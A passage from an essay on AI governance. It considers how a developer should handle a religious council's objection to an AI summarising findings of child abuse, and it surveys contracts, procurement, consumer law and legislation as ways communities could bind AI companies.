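Suppose a public inquiry finds that teachers at a religious community's boarding school abused children and that the community's council knew. The developer proposes that the AI summarise what courts and public inquiries have found about abuse in any institution. The council objects that discipline in its schools is an internal matter, that outsiders will use the findings to attack the faith, and that some of the abuse took place during a restricted rite.

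The developer divides the question the same way as before. The treatment of children is not knowledge that custom restricts, so the council has no veto over it. The list does cover the rite itself. The council can dispute this division before the reviewers, but the AI keeps reporting the findings while they decide, because the council would benefit if the AI withheld them.

Checking spokespeople matters even more here because the council is both the community's recognised body and the subject of the findings. The developer can't rely on it alone, so it also contacts former pupils, including some who have left the community or whom the council has expelled. It asks them what they don't want published, since the council can be exposed without naming the children.

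The hearing can still improve the rule. Suppose the council shows that a court acquitted one teacher and that a widely copied news story confuses the school with another. The AI should get both points right. The developer also accepts that a summary need not describe the rite in more detail than readers need to understand the offence. The developer adds these points to the rule, and the panel votes again. The majority decides, and the council's opposition counts only through the votes of participants it persuades. The developer publishes its reasons, including the corrections it accepted.

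*Decentralising LLM Alignment* warns that its own proposal carries this danger, since people could use respect for cultural values to justify oppression. The scheme reduces the danger by limiting the veto according to subject, not a community's trustworthiness, so the same community could lose this case but win one about its songs.

Undocumented abuse is harder to handle. If the only source is an anonymous post, the AI should treat it as it would an anonymous accusation against any school or company. But a community that punishes members for talking to outsiders will have fewer documented cases, so the developer should not treat a lack of official findings as evidence that nothing happened.

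### Who could bind a developer

The reviewers in this scheme can only advise a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic until it gives up some control over its own constitution.

Existing agreements mostly concern data. One example is a partnership between Sandy Bay Ojibway First Nation, an Indigenous technology company and a Montréal AI centre (Nichols, 2026, *CEIMIA, Animikii partner with Manitoba First Nation on stewardship of Indigenous data*). The United Nations magazine article by Miole and Park mentions a voice AI project led by members of First Nations, and another project in which speakers of Taiwan's Indigenous languages help create the data. Projects like these let a community decide what to contribute and on what terms, but none gives it power over a leading company's general chatbot.

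Religious groups are seeking broader promises. CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) describes the first meeting of the Faith-AI Covenant, in New York, which Anthropic and OpenAI attended. One of its leaders, Joanna Shields, hopes it will produce principles from many faiths that companies will follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, said religious communities have different priorities, so the common text may be too general to settle a dispute about any one of them. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that talks about making AI ethical start from the assumption that companies will build it. On that view, a community that wanted to refuse the system may instead be negotiating over its answers.

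A contract would be the most direct way to bind a company. The developer could agree to follow the reviewers' rulings and to pay a fixed sum for each serious breach, since the harm from revealing a ceremony is hard to price afterwards. If the reviewers acted as arbitrators, a 1958 UN convention would help the community enforce the awards in more than 170 countries. But the company would need a reason to sign. A community with unpublished recordings could offer access to them, while one whose ceremonies are already in print may have only the threat of bad publicity.

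Public buyers have more leverage. An education ministry could make the scheme a condition of buying a chatbot for its schools, although the condition might cover only the version it bought. Consumer law can help once a company has made a public promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but a community can't bring its own case under that law, and the commission might not find that any consumer was deceived.

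Legislation could apply to every developer in a country. A US law that ordered chatbots to withhold published material would probably face a serious free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. A law that required companies to consult, give reasons and submit to review would be easier to defend because it wouldn't dictate any answer. It would also protect communities less, since a company could complete every step and still let its chatbot explain the ceremony. Neither a law nor a contract could recall models that people have already downloaded and run on their own computers.
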